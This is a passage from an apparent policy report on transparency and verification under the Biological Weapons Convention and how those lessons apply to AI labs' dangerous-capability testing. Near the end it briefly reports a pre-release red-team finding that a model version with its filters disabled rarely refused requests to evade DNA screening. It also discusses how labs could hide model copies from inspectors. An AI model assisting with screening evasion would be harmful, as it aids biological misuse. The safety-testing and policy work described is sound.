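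Cross and Carus also point out that years of Russian accusations have not led any other country, as far as anyone knows, to start a program. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most governments did not believe the accusations and so had no reason to react. Cross and Carus also stress that intelligence agencies can rarely detect a small secret program, so one could exist undetected. They accept that fear of an enemy's weapons motivated some programs, especially before the treaty took effect in 1975. Carus, who co-wrote the 2005 article in favor of threat characterization, also has a stake in the question.

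Suspicion has probably contributed to some weapons programs, but nobody knows how often it was decisive. Tucker's warning about an arms race is therefore plausible but unproven. The damage to American credibility after 2001 is better documented.

The reassuring part of Cross and Carus's argument doesn't carry over easily to AI either. They expect no biological arms race, mainly because armies have found biological weapons nearly useless. Hacking tools are useful to armies and spies every day, so a government that suspects a rival of having better ones has a strong reason to build its own. Within months of the Mythos announcement, Zhou Hongyi argued that China needed an equivalent.

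## How do the Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures work, and have they built confidence?

The United States left Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson out of its declarations under the confidence-building measures (CBMs), the Biological Weapons Convention's only formal tool for openness. Each year, governments fill in forms about their laboratories, biodefense programs and related matters, and send them to a small United Nations office in Geneva. More governments take part than ever before, but few officials regularly read other countries' forms, and no one has the job of checking them. The exchange has therefore done little to settle suspicions between rivals, although it has made some omissions easier to spot and harder to explain.

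### What governments declare

Members agreed on the exchange in 1986, at the second of their review conferences, which take place about every five years. It was meant to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about biological work. The first forms covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications and contacts between scientists. In 1991, members expanded the list from four topics to eight and gave biodefense programs their own form. The last revision came in 2011, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). That revision dropped the form on contacts between scientists, so the present set has no Form D.

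| Form | What a government declares |
|---|---|
| **Cover sheet** | Whether it has nothing to declare, or nothing new, on each of the other forms |
| **A, part 1** | Research centers and laboratories, mainly those with the highest level of containment |
| **A, part 2** | National biodefense research and development programs |
| **B** | Unusual outbreaks of infectious disease, and similar events caused by toxins |
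| **C** | Its efforts to encourage scientists to publish and share their results |
| **E** | Laws, regulations and similar measures |
| **F** | Past offensive and defensive programs |
| **G** | Vaccine factories |

Form A, part 2 comes closest to the problem AI labs face, because it deals with protective work that outsiders could mistake for weapons work. A government first states whether it has a biodefense program. If so, it describes the program's aims, main lines of research, and total funding and its source. It also states what share of the money goes to contractors such as companies and universities, summarizes their work, and supplies a chart of who reports to whom.

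The government then describes each facility that devotes a substantial share of its resources to the program. It gives the facility's location, funding, and laboratory floor area at each containment level. It reports how many of the staff are soldiers, civilians, scientists, and technicians, and explains the facility's policy on publishing research. It also lists the kinds of germs and toxins under study and any outdoor tests with biological aerosols, which are fine mists of germs.

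Many of these questions are relevant to purpose as well as capability. An analyst will worry more about a laboratory where soldiers do the research and may not publish it than about one where civilians publish nearly everything. Outdoor aerosol tests are useful for designing detectors, but weapons developers need them too, so a government that declares its tests in advance has less to explain if others discover them.

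The form covers a country's national program, not just one ministry's work, so it is hard to defend the Bush administration's apparent view that the American declarations covered only the Defense Department. The form does have a gap, because a government may not have to describe a large institute that spends only a small part of its budget on biodefense, even if that part is the most sensitive work in the country.

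### Who submits the forms, and who reads them

No more than half of the treaty's members submitted forms in any year before 2021. The number submitting passed 100 for the first time in 2023 and reached a record 113 in 2024, or about 60% of the membership. By September 12, 2025, 108 governments had sent in that year's forms, and the support unit expected another record.

According to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), Daniel Feakes, the unit's chief, told members at an August 2025 meeting that the number of countries that had never taken part had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, and that 63 countries had submitted forms in every one of the past six years. Feakes credited much of the growth in participation to outreach. Since 2022, the unit had trained 1,888 people from 145 member countries. Voluntary donations paid for most of this, and Feakes warned that the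 progress could reverse if they stopped.

All members can read one another's forms, but each government decides whether the public may see its own. Only 31 of the 104 sets submitted in 2023 were public (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024, *BWC confidence-building measures*). The public share was about 35% in August 2025. Some governments may not know that their forms are restricted, because an official chose that setting years ago and nobody has checked it since.

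Even officials who can read every form often don't. In late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 participants at a workshop for the national officials who handle the treaty. Only 7% said they regularly read other countries' forms, while 34% sometimes did, 30% hardly ever did, and 29% never did. Feakes cautioned that the sample was not representative, and intelligence analysts may read the forms more closely than the officials who compile them. Still, governments can't assume that anyone abroad will read their declarations, which can take weeks to prepare.

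### What practitioners think is wrong

Shearer and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, interviewed 53 people from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024. Thirty-eight worked on or with national delegations to the treaty, and 15 were independent experts. Most of the delegations came from countries that submit forms regularly, and many of the governments they approached did not reply. The sample therefore leans toward people who think the exchange is worth some effort, so their complaints are stronger evidence that it has problems.

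Interviewees disagreed about whether governments have to take part. In 1986, the convention's members called the measures "politically binding". Some interviewees considered this a real commitment because members had adopted the measures by consensus. Others thought that anything outside the treaty's text was voluntary. In practice, taking part is voluntary, because a government that submits nothing faces no penalty.

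Many interviewees also doubted that states would declare anything incriminating, or anything that outsiders could not already learn elsewhere. Forms can contain innocent errors too, because governments differ on what counts as biodefense, translators render key terms differently, and some officials don't have time to check their figures. Members have no routine way to ask about a puzzling form, so they can't easily tell these errors from deception. Article V allows formal consultations, but interviewees considered those too confrontational for asking why a form omits a laboratory.

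The forms' data on floor area and vaccine factories are also less informative than they were in 1991. The forms date from a time when people expected a weapons program to be a large, secret government enterprise. Scientists can now do in a small room what once took a factory, and much dangerous research does not need the highest containment. Universities and private companies have abilities that only governments used to have, and many of their laboratories never appear on the forms.

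Finally, hardly anyone analyzes the answers. The support unit, which has four staff positions, may publish participation statistics but has no mandate to study what the forms contain. Governments may submit in any of the six official UN languages, and by an earlier estimate, human translation of everything would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's annual budget. Shearer and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which governments see little use for the forms, put little effort into them, and so make them even less useful.

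### Which faults could members fix?

Some remedies need no international agreement. A country that has never taken part could start with a single form and add others later. The first submission takes by far the most work, and most countries that complete one continue to take part. Of the 128 countries that had made their first submission by 2020, 88 took part in at least half of the years that followed. Governments could also publish most of their answers and restrict only the sensitive ones.

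Other remedies would need consensus. Shearer and colleagues suggest a central office or working group to analyze the forms, and a friendly procedure for asking about them. Several interviewees wanted governments to describe their research programs instead of measuring laboratories and listing papers that anyone can find online. *A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention* would have the support unit compare submissions and flag inconsistencies for members to examine. But each new question adds work, and interviewees repeatedly warned that longer forms could discourage governments from submitting them.

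These changes would help considerably with ignorance and carelessness but much less with lying. Russia told the other members in August 2025 that it had taken part every year since the exchange began in 1987. When the exchange began, the Soviet Union was running a huge secret biological weapons program. A better form would not have stopped Soviet officials from leaving the program out, though a reader with the right to ask questions might have made the lie harder to keep up.

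Members can also propose new questions for hostile reasons. Russia wants governments to declare military biological work they do in other countries. This information would be useful, and the American-funded laboratories in Ukraine show why someone might ask for it. But several of Shearer's interviewees thought the proposal was politically motivated and would make ordinary scientific aid look sinister. One was interested in the information but could not take the proposal seriously because it came from Russia, which might use the answers in propaganda.

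### What the forms still achieve

Feakes told members that the measures were not designed to judge whether a country is obeying the treaty. Held to a more modest standard, they have some value, and their most important benefit is probably a written baseline. Without the American declarations, critics could still have called the three secret projects unwise or illegal, but they could not have shown that the government's own account was incomplete.

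A baseline can also protect an honest government. *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control* notes that full declarations would make it easier to support or rebut the long-standing accusations that China and Russia never fully ended their offensive weapons work and that the United States does illegal research in laboratories abroad. The forms are too patchy to settle either accusation.

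Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting answers for the forms also showed them which of their own agencies did biological work and where their laws had gaps. The White House might have learned about the Pentagon's germ factory in Nevada from a thorough yearly survey rather than from reporters. However, Feakes reported that in many countries the official who fills in the forms has no legal authority to demand answers from other parts of the government.

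### The working group in late 2026

Members tried to add inspections through a binding protocol, but those negotiations collapsed in 2001. In 2022, they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with confidence-building as one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block its report.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chair circulated that October, contains fairly cautious proposals on the forms. The support unit would run a training program and compile factual information to help members see trends. Countries that struggle with the forms could submit them in stages. Members would begin reviewing the forms at the next review conference, in 2027, and repeat the review every five years. A new online platform would collect lessons from voluntary transparency exercises. These steps would make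 the forms easier to complete and perhaps more up to date, but the section assigns no one to check whether the answers are true.

The group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and scheduled an extra session for February, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). At their annual meeting the week after the December session, the members could not agree on a program of work and dealt only with procedure.

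Delegates made more progress in August 2026, agreeing on the whole confidence-building section after a dispute over how to balance changes to the forms against voluntary measures. On the last day, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study the compromise. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had by then accepted 93.5% of the full draft, either formally or in informal talks. These agreements are provisional, because a country that rejects the final report is not bound by its earlier agreement to individual paragraphs.

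Delegates still disagreed on some of the hardest issues, including economic sanctions and limits on exports, when later bodies should need consensus, and whether any future verification should be legally binding. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode without an agreement. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted that only five days of negotiation were left.

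The five-day session opened on December 7, 2026, with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported his warning that AI could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons. Even a successful session would only send recommendations to the 2027 conference.

### Options between a form and an inspectorate

More ambitious ideas come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological risks. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) looked for measures that would go further than the present forms but be more practical than full verification. They doubt that traditional verification would work well, because biology is so widespread in the economy and so much of it has both peaceful and harmful uses.

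Their options fall into three groups: ways to collect and analyze data, procedures for doing so, and institutions to run them. The procedures include remote monitoring, exchanges of scientists, and channels for whistleblowers. The authors do not endorse every option, but they recommend six steps:

1. Define the kinds of weapons program that the measures should be able to reveal.
2. Test whether AI can find warning signs in publicly available information.
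3. Run a trial of site visits at which visitors collect samples and data while protecting commercial secrets.
4. Modernize the confidence-building forms.
5. Create a standard process through which members can show that they comply and assess one another.
6. Strengthen the support unit, as a step toward a full international organization.

The first step fixes a basic weakness of the current forms. Members cannot decide which questions to ask until they agree on what a modern weapons program would look like.

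Stiefel and colleagues also distinguish three things a weapons program needs. Capacity means resources such as buildings, money and staff. Capability means the knowledge to use them. Intent is the motive, which they consider perhaps the most important of the three and the hardest to discover. Fort Detrick, once the center of the American weapons program, has far more capacity today than it had then, but does peaceful research. Al-Qaeda had some resources for a biological program but lacked the knowledge, and looked for people who had it.

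The forms mostly record capacity, such as floor area and staff numbers. A powerful AI model mainly supplies capability, which a government can acquire without adding a laboratory or hiring a scientist. This is a serious problem for the system, and it will get worse as models improve.

### AI as a subject and as a tool

The current forms have no section on AI. A government that paid for model evaluations as part of its biodefense program could reasonably report them on Form A, but a company's own tests are not a national program and would probably go unreported. The confidence-building section of the October 2025 draft does not mention AI either, although another section encourages members to watch for dangers from new technologies. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover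 AI-enabled risks. The proposed review of the forms would be an obvious place to start doing this, but on the draft's timetable it would not begin before 2027.

Governments have shown more interest in AI as a way to check compliance. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty and develop an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain in the speech what the system would examine or who would control it. At the August 2026 session, the United States was still raising questions about draft wording on legally binding verification.

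The forms would be a sensible place to try this. The support unit holds more than 2,300 submissions going back to 1987. A language model could translate them, compare each country's answers from year to year, and look for laboratories that appear in scientific papers but not on a form. Some of Shearer's interviewees worried that there were too few submissions to train such a tool. That is much less of a concern now because a general-purpose model can read a form without special training.

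Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The support unit's website can already translate public forms automatically, but not restricted ones, because the translation relies on outside software. Most forms are restricted, and sending them to a company's model would raise the same objection. Iran has also opposed letting the unit use public sources when it compiles information about the forms. Such a restriction would rule out the most useful comparisons.

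Even with full access, a model could only find contradictions between existing records, so it would miss a secret laboratory that had left no trace in them. Beijing also would not readily accept a verdict from an American system, since Chinese officials already regard some foreign AI tests as smears.

### What AI labs should copy, and what they should avoid

The best feature for labs to copy is the fixed list of questions, with answers due on the same date each year. A company that chooses its own topics can drop an awkward one without anybody noticing. If it must answer every question, even with "nothing to declare", others can see what it skipped and can later hold a false answer against it.

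The biodefense form also contains better questions than its reputation suggests. Labs could report who pays for their tests, which contractors take part, who receives the results and what their publication rules are. These answers would be evidence of the tests' purpose and would give an attacker very little help. The question about outdoor aerosol tests is a good model too, because it deals directly with the work most likely to alarm a neighbor. The equivalent for an AI lab might be training a model to get better at causing harm so that testers can see how dangerous it could become.

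Labs should not copy the rule that covers only facilities with a substantial share of biodefense work. A handful of people may run a company's most sensitive tests, and any threshold based on budget or headcount would exclude them. Labs also need a common definition of an evaluation, or each company will decide for itself what to leave out. Counting tests or testers would be a poor substitute for describing the work, just as reporting a laboratory's floor area is a poor substitute for describing what it does.

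Each company should publish its answers by default, marking any it withholds and giving a reason. The person who compiles the declaration needs the authority to get answers from every team, including those that serve military customers. Before the first declaration comes out, the labs should settle who will read it, who will pay for that work, and how quickly a company must reply to questions. The treaty's members left those matters open in 1986 and are still negotiating them 40 years later.

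## What have visits and inspections added to declarations?

Visits let outsiders compare a government's declaration with the site itself. They have exposed lies that outsiders could not have found from declarations alone, but mostly when the visitors already knew what to look for. Chemical weapons inspectors have much stronger powers than anyone has over biology, and people most often propose copying their methods.

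### The Soviet program behind a civilian name

In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian pharmaceutical complex that developed and produced biological weapons. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on such weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The Defense Ministry ran another five laboratories.

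Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when a weapons factory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax. They did little until late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all the visits, American and British leaders then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information (*The Trilateral Agreement*, 2002). In 1990 Gorbachev invited their experts to see some of Biopreparat's sites.

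The visitors toured four institutes in January 1991. The two sides had agreed on the sites beforehand, and the long negotiations gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratory and some of the chambers for testing germ aerosols. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that specialized milling machines were for grinding salt. These explanations were suspicious largely because Pasechnik had told the visitors what the equipment was for. Ken Alibek, who was on the Soviet side and later defected too, confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

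A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It found rotting bunkers and derelict weapons-filling lines from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons program in reserve.

### The trilateral agreement and why it stalled

In September 1992, the US, UK and Russian governments issued a joint statement in which Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research funding by 30%. Russia also agreed to let the other two countries visit any non-military biological site at any time, as long as they respected commercial secrets. The three governments left military sites for later negotiation, and the visitors never got into them.

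American and British teams visited three new Russian sites in 1993 and 1994 and returned to Obolensk. At the new sites they found large-scale production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers, more containment than the current work needed, and space for filling weapons. This was good evidence that Moscow had broken the treaty after 1975, but Kelly says it was not conclusive. The teams also lost time over what counted as a site. Two of the factories shared their grounds with other suspicious organizations, and Russia would open the neighboring buildings only if the visitors gave up a visit to a different site.

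The return visits did lasting damage by turning the American drug industry against inspections. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice President Al Gore intervened, though Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company commercially. A similar visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went smoothly. The Russians suspected Evans of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Government advisers helped Evans decide how to handle requests for access, and the company showed the visitors that it had done nothing illegal.

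By 1994 the talks were mostly about rules for future visits. The United States and Britain gave confidential accounts of their own past weapons programs, but Russia's account was far less complete than they had expected. Western leaders also had other business with Moscow that looked more likely to succeed. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that Washington never answered. Russia maintains that it has no biological weapons stockpile and does no illegal development, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

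Kelly thought reciprocity had been a mistake, though a hard one to avoid. It kept the Russians in the talks, but it also let them answer questions about their own program with accusations about other countries' programs.

### What a civilian label is worth

After Biopreparat, a laboratory's civilian or private status should give a foreign government little reassurance. Asking the staff would not fully settle the matter either. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level weapons decisions, according to a paper from the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction at the US National Defense University. Employees of an AI lab could likewise describe their tests honestly without knowing what an intelligence agency does with the results.

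The Soviet sites had equipment that did not fit their stated purpose, and this gave them away. A vaccine factory has no obvious need for a chamber that can withstand explosions. An AI evaluation can have the same kind of mismatch. If a company says it wants to know whether its model crosses a danger threshold, but its staff kept improving the model's attacks for months after it crossed that threshold, visitors should ask why.

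### The inspection protocol that failed

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began working on inspections of their own while the trilateral visits were still under way. In 1993, a group of government experts evaluated 21 possible measures and concluded that combinations of them would strengthen the treaty. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) reports that after six years the draft still had more than 1,000 passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

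In 2001, the Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant facilities, opened a random selection of them to visits, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July, saying it would not work. American officials also worried about exposing biodefense secrets, and drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal trade secrets. Kelly believed that Pfizer's experience in 1994 had contributed to the decision.

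Most other countries replied that the protocol could increase confidence while protecting legitimate secrets, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2012). Random visits would surely have missed some cheating, since the trilateral teams could not settle whether Russia had stopped even with a defector's help. But an imperfect check can still make cheating riskier, and the alternative was no inspections at all. Meeting one American objection would also have worsened the other, because inspections strong enough to catch more cheaters would have exposed more secrets.

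Revill and colleagues note that other major powers shared some of Washington's concerns. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, points out that China, Cuba, Iran and Libya had resisted moving to Tóth's compromise, and became eager to resume negotiations only after the United States had killed it. At a conference that November, an American official publicly accused several countries of having weapons programs. Some delegates suspected the accusations were meant to avoid questions about the secret American biodefense projects that reporters had revealed in September. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting broke up without a final declaration.

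### Visits by invitation

With no protocol, some governments began inviting others to look at their work. France's *A peer review mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2011) proposed the idea, drawing on how countries review one another's controls on money laundering. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (Espona, 2024) describes the six reviews governments had held by then.

France hosted the first such visit in December 2013. Experts from nine countries, including China, India and the United States, spent three days hearing about French safety rules and export controls, and visited two civilian laboratories. They found it useful to see how the rules worked in practice, though some would have preferred formal verification. In 2015, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands held an exercise closer to an audit. Each country's experts read the others' declarations on biodefense and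 legislation, met to clear up unclear points, and then visited five facilities to check the declarations against what they saw. No outsiders took part and the written assessments are not public, so the exercise was more useful to the three governments than to anyone who doubted them.

Germany offered a harder test in August 2016, when it opened the armed forces' Institute of Microbiology in Munich to 20 government representatives, including Americans, Indonesians, Nigerians and Saudis. The group included no Russian or Chinese experts. Filippa Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, attended as an independent observer and described the visit in *Increasing Transparency in Biodefence* (2016).

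The visitors walked through about 60 rooms, many of them storerooms. An escort fetched keys for locked doors, but four rooms stayed sealed because of asbestos. Two visitors put on protective suits and entered the high-containment laboratory while the others watched through a window. The institute held more than 400 strains of anthrax, and one visitor remarked that such pathogens could be misused. Others answered that nothing they had seen suggested work on a weapon or a way to deliver one. The equipment fitted the declared purpose, and only some animal cages, bought years earlier for emergencies, looked unused.

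The visitors reported that they were reassured about the institute's peaceful purpose, but the expert leading the discussion would not write "full compliance" because they had not seen everything. They had also asked for a report on safety incidents and never received it. They attributed this to an oversight or a lack of time, which was a fair guess about a friendly host, but a Russian inspector might have treated the omission as much more significant.

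The visit was decent evidence about one institute but only weak evidence about Germany as a whole, since a government with a secret program could show visitors a clean laboratory somewhere else. Iran has warned that voluntary visits may create a false sense of assurance, and Russia complained in a diplomatic note of October 2018 that one such exercise produced "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". China says that voluntary measures must not get in the way of a binding protocol. These governments have their own reasons to find fault, but Espona agrees that the host's control over the topic, the guests and the information limits how much the visits can reassure everyone. A standard format might help, with access rules settled beforehand and observers from every region.

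### Lentzos on trust in biodefense

Lentzos drew a different lesson from Munich, that people, procedures and know-how mattered more than equipment, because controlling biological weapons means managing "a knowledge-based risk". The organizers had based the rules on chemical weapons inspections, so visitors could ask for formal interviews, photographs and map coordinates, but they used none of these. One of the two teams declined a second tour of the laboratories and asked instead to hear how the institute oversees risky research. Future visits should therefore leave more time for conversation, and the visitors should meet beforehand to agree on their questions.

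*Advancing transparency and building trust in biodefense* (2022), a King's College London summary of wider research led by Lentzos, argues that Cold War methods of checking compliance are increasingly out of date and that governments also need qualitative evidence about how laboratories work. It recommends combining binding rules such as licenses, shared norms such as codes of practice, and good examples that others can copy. Declarations, visits and published research can give a reasonable indication of a country's intentions if they agree year after year, though no single visit proves that the country is obeying the treaty.

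Conversation works well with people who want to be understood, but hosts with something to hide may also be happy to talk, as the Soviet hosts were in 1991. Dando and Whitby (2025), of the University of Bradford, think the biological treaty will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the chemical one. The two views are compatible if conversation comes first and a tougher procedure is available when the answers are unconvincing.

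### What chemical inspectors can do

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The treaty's strictest rules cover sarin and the other agents subject to the one-tonne limit. A country may make these agents only at a single small, declared facility, apart from small amounts for research, medicine or protection. The treaty limits the size of the reaction vessels so that the facility could not easily supply an army. Inspectors check that the amounts match the declaration and suit the stated purpose, and that nobody has diverted any. Many ordinary chemical plants must also make declarations and accept occasional inspections.

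Revill and colleagues quote a former UN inspector who said that chemical companies accepted all this partly out of "historical guilt" about their industry's role in chemical weapons. Drug companies felt no such guilt about biological weapons, and AI companies are probably more like drug companies in this respect.

Inspectors have overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They are much less able to find what a member leaves out of its declaration. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stockpile the year before. Russia denied responsibility.

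### Managed access, step by step

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory. The host may protect its secrets under rules known as managed access, but it may not refuse the inspection outright.

1. **Request.** The accusing country names the site and explains its concern. The OPCW's governing council can stop an abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.
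2. **Perimeter.** The host and the inspectors agree on a boundary around the site. They monitor the exits so that nobody can drive the evidence away unseen.
3. **Negotiation.** The host explains what it needs to protect, and the two sides discuss where the inspectors will go. The host must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
4. **Shielding.** The host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. It may also let the inspectors pick a number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector.
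5. **Another way to answer.** If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item has nothing to do with the accusation.
6. **Report.** The inspectors describe what they found and how well the host cooperated, so a refusal goes on the record.

The fifth step keeps hosts from using the procedure as an excuse. Germany's hosts in Munich followed a mild version of the procedure. They covered the names on office doors, kept any photographs themselves and allowed only a brief look at laboratory notebooks, but promised a reason and an alternative whenever they refused a request. In Russia, the hosts used the limits on access to avoid questions, and Kelly found that such abuse creates more suspicion. No member requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the full procedure would work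 against a member determined to cheat.

### Which methods suit something anyone can copy?

A company can copy a model's weights in minutes and store the copy on a few drives, without changing the original. Any method that depends on counting or locating dangerous items therefore fails for weights.

| Method | Why it works for germs or chemicals | How well it suits model weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantity limits** | An attack on an army or a city takes a lot of material | Not at all. One copy is enough to make all the others. |
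| **Routine visits to declared sites** | Material and equipment mostly stay where they are | Partly. Visitors can see how a lab guards and uses a declared model, but not whether it has another copy. |
| **Challenge inspections** | Factories are hard to clean out in a few days | Poorly for the file, which someone could move before the inspectors landed. Better for staff, contracts and computer records. |
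| **Managed access** | Inspectors can answer a narrow question without learning everything else | Well. They can question a model without ever holding its weights. |
| **A full history of the program** | Records, buildings and witnesses have to agree | Well. Inventing years of consistent records is hard, and one employee can expose the lie. |

Managed access probably has the most to offer. Nuclear experts have worked on how to confirm that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium without revealing the bomb's design. In 2009, scientists demonstrated a prototype that measured the plutonium behind an "information barrier" and reported only whether it met the agreed criteria. An AI lab could similarly run inspectors' questions on its own computers and release only the scores. It could also give inspectors a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights, so that they could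 confirm on a later visit that a file was the same one they had tested. Neither method would reveal a second model that the lab had not mentioned.

Because models can be copied, inspectors are also a greater risk. A visitor to Munich who memorized the layout of a laboratory would have taken away very little, but an inspector who copied a model without safeguards would leave with all its capabilities. Access to the weights should therefore be much tighter than access to people and records, which fortunately are better evidence of purpose.

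The Soviet case suggests relying less on searches and more on witnesses to find hidden copies of a model. Kelly's teams knew where to look because Pasechnik had told them, and a visitor is far less likely to notice a file than a germ factory. Checking hardware helps somewhat, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, which can't be copied the way a file can. But a small team could test or misuse a hidden model on far fewer chips, and an inspector walking past the machines couldn't tell what they were running.

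## What should a lab disclose about its tests, and what should it withhold?

Inspectors and foreign analysts can check a lab's account of its tests for contradictions only if the lab provides one. AI labs already publish long accounts, mainly to show that a model is safe to release. Someone who suspects weapons work needs different information, such as who ordered the tests, who paid for them and who received the results. Labs should publish nearly all of this information, since it wouldn't help an attacker. They should usually withhold dangerous content, such as working instructions, complete question sets and unpatched software flaws.

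### What labs publish now

Most leading labs publish a safety framework and, for each major model, a system card with the test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) has sections on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, on possible attackers, and on safeguards. It groups the main biological tests by the danger level they help assess, so readers can see which decision each test served.

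*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that some of the newer tests measure general scientific skill. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. In another test, by Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A weapons program would value the same skills, so a suspicious reader will care a great deal that the organisms were harmless and the laboratory was simulated.

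Test titles can sound alarming without that context. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, lists a "Coronavirus-ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen" among its safety tests. ACE2 is the human protein that the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells, so someone who saw only the title might think the work involved a more infectious virus. Labs should assume that a hostile government will quote such titles out of context, much as Russia used an American patent for a mosquito-releasing drone.

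The best evidence of defensive purpose from the GPT-6.2 launch comes from an outside tester. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, including to an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found that another early version, with only its separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests to evade DNA screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards had always refused these requests, so the weakness was in a backup layer. Still, the report lets outsiders see who ran the test, when, and what OpenAI changed because of it.

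A more basic limitation of system cards is that labs write them for models they are announcing, so a secret weapons tool would never get one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to what a suspicious government needs, because it belongs to a recurring series about the whole company. It has sections on unreleased models, what Anthropic redacts, and changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report.

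### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria, in six parts, for reporting chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025).

| Part | What the lab has to report |
|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | The attacker and weapon the test concerns, the scores that would suggest danger or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
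| **Construction and grading** | The number and type of questions, how the testers wrote and checked the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| **Elicitation** | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the methods testers used to get its best performance |
| **Performance** | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
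| **Baseline** | How people did on the same test and who they were, or another comparison if a human one makes no sense |
| **Interpretation** | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, forecasts for future models, the time allowed for weighing the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting it partly, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere. The standard covers question sets and similar tests, but not expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. Scores reflect only the quality of the reporting, so a lab could get full marks for a complete description of a poor test.

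McCaslin and colleagues give an example of good practice in setting a threshold. Before running a multiple-choice test, an imaginary lab registers a threshold of 60% with an outside body, so it can't change the threshold after seeing the result. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, because even novices score 60%. A higher score would be weak evidence of danger and would call for more tests.

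Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, later applied it to three system cards from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed of the time. Counting the best treatment of each criterion in any of the reports, the labs fully met 8 of 23 criteria and partly met another 8. No single test came close to that total. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

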